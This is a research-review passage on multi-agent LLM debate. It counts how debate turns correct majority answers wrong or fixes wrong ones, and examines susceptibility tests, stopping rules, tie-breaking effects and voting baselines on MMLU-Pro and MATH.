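Researchers could resolve much of the uncertainty without new debates if the transcripts still exist. They could apply four decision rules to the same answers: a vote on the first round, a vote on the last round, a plain count of every answer and the Free-MAD score. If all four used the same tie-breaking rule, any difference in results would come from how each rule weighs the answers.

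## Corrections and losses counted over 6,925 debates

A debate can replace a correct first majority answer with a wrong one, which Free-MAD tries to prevent, but it can also correct a wrong majority. Final accuracy reflects only the net effect. Li and colleagues counted the two changes separately, as collapses and corrections.

Three copies of one model answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, then debated for three rounds in the all-to-all layout. The prompt told agents to review the others' reasoning and to change their answer only if they found "a genuine logical error" in their own. This instruction is close to required criticism, although agents didn't have to name an error.

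For GLM-4.6, a large Chinese model that they ran with its reasoning mode off, 200 debates came out like this:

| First majority | Right after debate | Wrong after debate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 146 | 6 | 152 |
| Wrong | 5 | 43 | 48 |
| Total | 151 | 49 | 200 |

The debate changed the outcome on 11 questions, but accuracy fell by only one question, from 76.0% to 75.5%. This looks like the flat accuracy that Choi and colleagues predicted.

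### The main count

The largest set covers six models. Li and colleagues calculated the effect of keeping the first majority answer every time and ignoring the debate. This would have prevented 251 collapses but lost 804 corrections, a net loss of 553 right answers.

These figures appear alongside the total of 6,925 debates, but the calculation covers only the 6,525 debates between open models. The net change is 553/6,525, or 8.5 percentage points. Adding the two proprietary models gives 253 collapses and 816 corrections, so debate produced a net gain of 563 correct answers in 6,925 debates, or 8.1 points.

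| Model | Debates | First vote (%) | Collapses | Corrections | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,003 | 50.7 | 86 | 98 | 0.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 2,161 | 50.6 | 112 | 174 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,161 | 45.3 | 50 | 461 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 200 | 28.0 | 3 | 71 | 34.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 200 | 85.0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 200 | 71.5 | 1 | 10 | 4.5 |

The two Qwen models account for 479 of the 563 answers gained. The other four gained 84 answers in 4,564 debates, or 1.8 points.

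The Qwen3-8B result looks suspicious. Its first vote was right only 28.0% of the time, but in another run on MMLU-Pro questions, its individual first answers were right 59.8% of the time. The questions may have been different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the program misread many first answers in the debates or that the model hadn't finished them. Later rounds could then have produced "corrections" without help from peers. In a separate comparison on 162 questions, Qwen3-8B got three right only when its copies debated and another three only when they revised alone.

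### Similar revision rates, different losses

Models can change their answers often in a debate without losing many correct majorities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B had nearly the same revision rates, 0.705 and 0.726, but Sonnet lost 2.15% of its correct majorities and Llama lost 8.46%.

Sonnet's figure comes from two collapses among 93 correct majorities. At Llama's rate there would have been about eight, and two or fewer would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

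One possible reason is that Sonnet's first majority was right 77.5% of the time, compared with 50.7% for Llama, so a Sonnet agent that followed its peers usually moved towards a right answer. But a high starting accuracy isn't enough to keep losses low, since Claude Haiku 4.5 started at 82.2% and lost 46 of 411 correct majorities (11.2%), even though it revised less often than Sonnet.

### Testing how easily a model changes its answer

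Li and colleagues also tried to predict which models would lose correct majorities. They challenged a model's answer to a question in eight separate trials. They used each of four strengths of challenge, from a vague suggestion to a confident argument, once on its own and once with a claim that other experts agreed.

Most challenges supported a randomly chosen wrong option, but the strongest challenge to a wrong answer supported the right one. A model's score on a question is the share of the eight challenges after which it changed its answer, so a model that changed after three scores 37.5%.

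The table gives averages for seven model families.

| Family (number of models) | Answers changed after a challenge (%) | Correct majorities lost in debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (1) | 11.3 | 0.0 |
| Google (2) | 28.8 | 0.3 |
| OpenAI (2) | 34.6 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic (1) | 45.0 | 2.2 |
| Phi (1) | 46.9 | 10.2 |
| Qwen (6) | 69.9 | 25.1 |
| Meta (1) | 77.4 | 8.5 |

The two rankings have a correlation of 0.893. But ranking the families by how often their first majority was wrong gives almost as high a correlation, 0.821. After adjusting for first-vote accuracy, the test's correlation is 0.767, which would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Seven families are too few to show that the test adds much beyond first-vote accuracy.

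Comparisons between individual models show the same pattern. The test and first-vote accuracy ranked 26 pairs of models differently. The test correctly predicted which model had the higher collapse rate in 14 of these pairs, and accuracy did so in 11, with one tie.

The 25.1% for Qwen is also misleading. Four of the six Qwen models had their reasoning mode on, and most of their responses stopped before giving a final answer, probably because they reached a 1,024-token limit. The program then took a letter from the unfinished text. In a rerun with reasoning off, these four models lost between 2.4% and 6.5% of their correct majorities, compared with 22% to 48% with it on. The ranking of families still held, with a correlation of 0.929, but the correlation across the 14 individual models fell from 0.860 to 0.623.

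The test also doesn't identify risky questions very well. Disagreement among the first answers was a better guide, which makes sense because a single agent switching can overturn a two-to-one majority. Checking for disagreement also requires no further responses once the agents have answered. The full test takes 16,200 responses for 200 questions, while running the debates takes about 3,000 and measures the losses directly. A reduced version of the test takes 1,800.

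### Rules for stopping risky debates

A program that could predict which debates were about to go wrong could restore the first majority answer in only those debates. Li and colleagues tried several rules for doing this on saved debates.

One rule used the susceptibility test to decide when to restore the first majority. The researchers fitted the rule on three models and then applied it to a fourth. It never intervened, because no setting that would have made it intervene improved accuracy on the first three models. A simpler cut-off on the test score prevented 97 collapses but lost 280 corrections.

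Other rules used the debate itself. In the six-model set, 149 of the 253 collapses began in round 1, so a change of majority in that round looks like a useful warning. The researchers tested a rule that restores the first majority after such a change, and a version that a program learned from other models. Both tests used a different set of debates, which included the four Qwen models with unfinished answers.

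| Rule | Debates | Collapses prevented | Corrections lost | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every first majority | 1,255 | 129 | 97 | +2.5 |
| Restore it if the majority changes in round 1 | 1,255 | 74 | 56 | +1.4 |
| Learned round-1 rule | 1,255 | 59 | 42 | +1.4 |
| Keep every first majority, rerun | 1,256 | 22 | 23 | −0.1 |
| Restore it if the majority changes in round 1, rerun | 1,256 | 16 | 17 | −0.1 |
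| Learned round-1 rule, rerun | 1,256 | 12 | 9 | +0.2 |

The round-1 rules worked on the original set, but completely ignoring the debate worked better. All 129 collapses came from the four faulty Qwen runs. When the researchers reran those models with reasoning off, the advantage nearly disappeared, with the learned rule gaining three answers in 1,256 debates and the simple rule losing one.

In the rerun, debate gained only one answer over the first vote, compared with 8.5 points in the larger set. Whether stopping a debate helps therefore depends on how many collapses and corrections a model produces, and an early change of majority can come before either.

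The researchers weighted collapses and corrections equally, which is right for measuring accuracy. A user might care more about keeping right answers, for example if people have already acted on them. In the larger set, ignoring every debate would be better only if a collapse did at least 3.2 times as much harm as a correction did good.

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reaches a similar result by a different method. Its program decides whether to start a debate by looking only at three independent answers. As the title suggests, signals from those answers can identify questions on which debate is unlikely to do harm, but not those on which it will help.

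### When the first vote is a tie

In the main study, when three agents give three different answers, the program breaks the tie alphabetically. If they answer B, F and H, it records B as the first majority. If F is right and all three agents later choose it, the program counts a correction, although no majority had chosen a wrong answer. If B is right and the agents later settle on F, it counts a collapse, although only one agent had chosen B.

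Debate is useful when it settles a tie correctly, but another independent answer might have settled it too. In a subset of 1,620 debates, 290 had a tie in the first vote, the last vote or both, so the rule for handling ties could affect many results.

Li and colleagues compare two rules for tied votes in three groups of mixed models, each with 200 questions. When they broke ties alphabetically, debate gained 14, 6 and 0 correct answers. When they counted ties as wrong, it gained 22, 8 and 7, because the first vote no longer got any answers right by alphabetical luck. The choice of rule changed the gain by up to four percentage points. They don't report the same comparison for the 6,525 debates, so it's unclear how many of the 804 corrections started as ties.

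Unreadable answers cause a similar problem. On GPQA, DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy rose from 56.1% to 74.7% after debate, with 47 corrections and 10 collapses. But 40 of its 198 debates had no readable first majority, which the program counted as a wrong answer. Mistral Small 4 had 21 corrections and 20 collapses on the same benchmark. Leaving out four debates without a valid first majority turns its net gain of one into a net loss of one.

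A stricter program that did not guess an answer from the last letter in the text could classify only 957 of the 1,620 debates. It put 55 of those 957 in a different category, so the counts for readable answers are fairly stable, but the check gives little information about the other 663 debates.

### Debate between reasoning models

Models that reason at length before answering might gain less from peers or be harder to mislead. Li and colleagues tested this in eleven runs using MMLU-Pro and the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. The models were four sizes of Qwen3, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

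The researchers compared debate with private revision, in which each agent sees only its own previous answer. Both started from the same saved first answers, so luck in round 0 can't explain a difference between them. This time, they counted ties as wrong and recorded them separately.

The ties column below shows how many groups had no majority at first but ended with the right answer. It was calculated from the paper's other figures.

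| Benchmark and model | Questions | First vote (%) | After debate (%) | Collapses | Corrections | Ties settled correctly | Right answers, private minus debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro: Qwen3-4B | 1,000 | 65.6 | 66.2 | 18 | 16 | 8 | −6 |
| MMLU-Pro: Qwen3-8B | 1,000 | 71.6 | 72.5 | 15 | 17 | 7 | −8 |
| MMLU-Pro: Qwen3-14B | 1,000 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 24 | 17 | 8 | −13 |
| MMLU-Pro: Qwen3-32B | 1,000 | 75.4 | 76.3 | 9 | 7 | 11 | −13 |
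| MMLU-Pro: R1-Distill | 1,000 | 47.2 | 47.2 | 87 | 42 | 45 | −44 |
| MMLU-Pro: gpt-oss, low effort | 2,000 | 69.2 | 73.3 | 43 | 78 | 46 | −26 |
| MMLU-Pro: gpt-oss, medium effort | 2,000 | 74.6 | 77.0 | 33 | 49 | 32 | −22 |
| MATH: Qwen3-8B | 1,324 | 94.9 | 95.8 | 6 | 7 | 11 | −14 |
| MATH: Qwen3-14B | 1,324 | 95.2 | 95.6 | 8 | 6 | 8 | −1 |
| MATH: R1-Distill | 1,324 | 78.3 | 81.4 | 72 | 22 | 91 | −29 |
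| MATH: gpt-oss, low effort | 1,324 | 87.2 | 92.6 | 7 | 20 | 58 | −50 |

Accuracy rose in ten of the eleven runs and stayed the same in the other, even though the runs together had more collapses (322) than corrections (281). Another 325 groups started without a majority and ended with the right answer, which brought the net gain to 284 answers, or 2.0 points.

About 37% of the 887 groups that started with three different answers ended up right. Picking one of the three at random would be right at most a third of the time, so it could have settled up to about 296 of these ties correctly, and fewer if the right answer was often missing. The researchers don't report how debate compares with a first vote that breaks ties at random, so the benefit from discussion could be much smaller than two points.

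More reasoning per answer helped gpt-oss-20b at least as much as debate did. On MMLU-Pro, raising its reasoning effort from low to medium increased the accuracy of the first vote from 69.2% to 74.6%. Three low-effort agents reached 73.3% after three rounds of debate. The comparison isn't exact because the researchers didn't report the total tokens for each setup or test a single longer attempt with a matched budget.

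*The Cost of Consensus* reports that debate beat voting by four points for Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Hard, but not on GSM-Hard. On 100 GSM-Hard problems, an independent vote scored 73.0%, debate 72.0% and revising alone 73.6%. The agents changed at most 6.1% of their answers in any round, far fewer than the smaller models without a reasoning mode did, so discussion could do little to help or harm accuracy.

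### Private revision and ties

Private revision produced fewer right answers than debate in all eleven runs, and in seven the difference was larger than its margin of error. This seems to contradict *The Cost of Consensus*, which found an advantage for isolated revision, but ties may explain part of the disagreement.

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison in twelve other tests of 2,000 questions each, most of them on MMLU-Pro. Private revision scored 1.4 to 4.8 points below debate when ties were counted as wrong. It led to fewer collapses into a wrong answer in every test, but it left more groups without a majority.

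Giving each tie the average score from random tie-breaking shrank the difference, which then ranged from 1.6 points in favour of debate to 0.4 in favour of private revision. Debate still led by more than the margin of error in seven of the twelve. Reading peers' answers seems to help a little, but much of the original lead came from agents agreeing on one answer and so avoiding ties. Groups of ten, as in *The Cost of Consensus*, should tie less often than groups of three, which would remove some of that advantage.

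The prompt may also have lowered private revision's score, since it told agents to review other experts' reasoning when there was none to read. The researchers retested two models with a neutral prompt for reviewing one's own answer. With ties counted as wrong, private revision still scored about 2.5 points below debate, so the original wording can't be the main reason for the gap.

### Three answers compared with twelve

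A full debate in these experiments produces twelve answers and the first vote counts only three, so even the 8.5 points in the main set could come from the nine extra answers. Li and colleagues don't report a vote over twelve independent answers.

Such a vote could be much more accurate than a vote of three, or less accurate, depending on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose a model picks the correct option out of ten 40% of the time and its wrong answers are spread evenly over the other nine. With ties broken at random, a vote of three is right 48% of the time and a vote of twelve about 87%. If its wrong answers are all the same, a vote of three is right 35% of the time and a vote of twelve only 25%.

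The researchers may already have most of the answers they need for a voting baseline. For each question in the 200-question sets, the full susceptibility test records nine first answers, and the debate adds three more. A vote over all twelve would be an imperfect baseline because the nine came from three different system prompts, but it would take almost no computation where the records survive.

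Other experiments suggest that discussion has little benefit over letting each model reconsider its answer alone. Hao and colleagues tested five copies of GPT-4o on 4,900 questions. The first vote scored 76.22%, and both a round of debate and a round of private reflection scored 77.35%. Debate and reflection each solved 107 questions that the other missed, but debate used 57% more tokens.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi cites a result more favourable to debate from Wunderlich and colleagues (2026), in which it beat self-consistency by 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro at comparable compute. *Statistical Scouting* also found a slight average lead for debate over voting, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

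Debate can have a larger lead over one long answer. In *Think More or Read More?*, Falcon3-7B scored 46.5% on MMLU-Pro with a single agent given room to reason at length and 55.3% with debate. Qwen2.5-7B scored almost the same both ways, at 49.5% and 49.8%. Self-consistency matched debate's advantage over the single agent without any messages, which suggests that the advantage came from the number of attempts.
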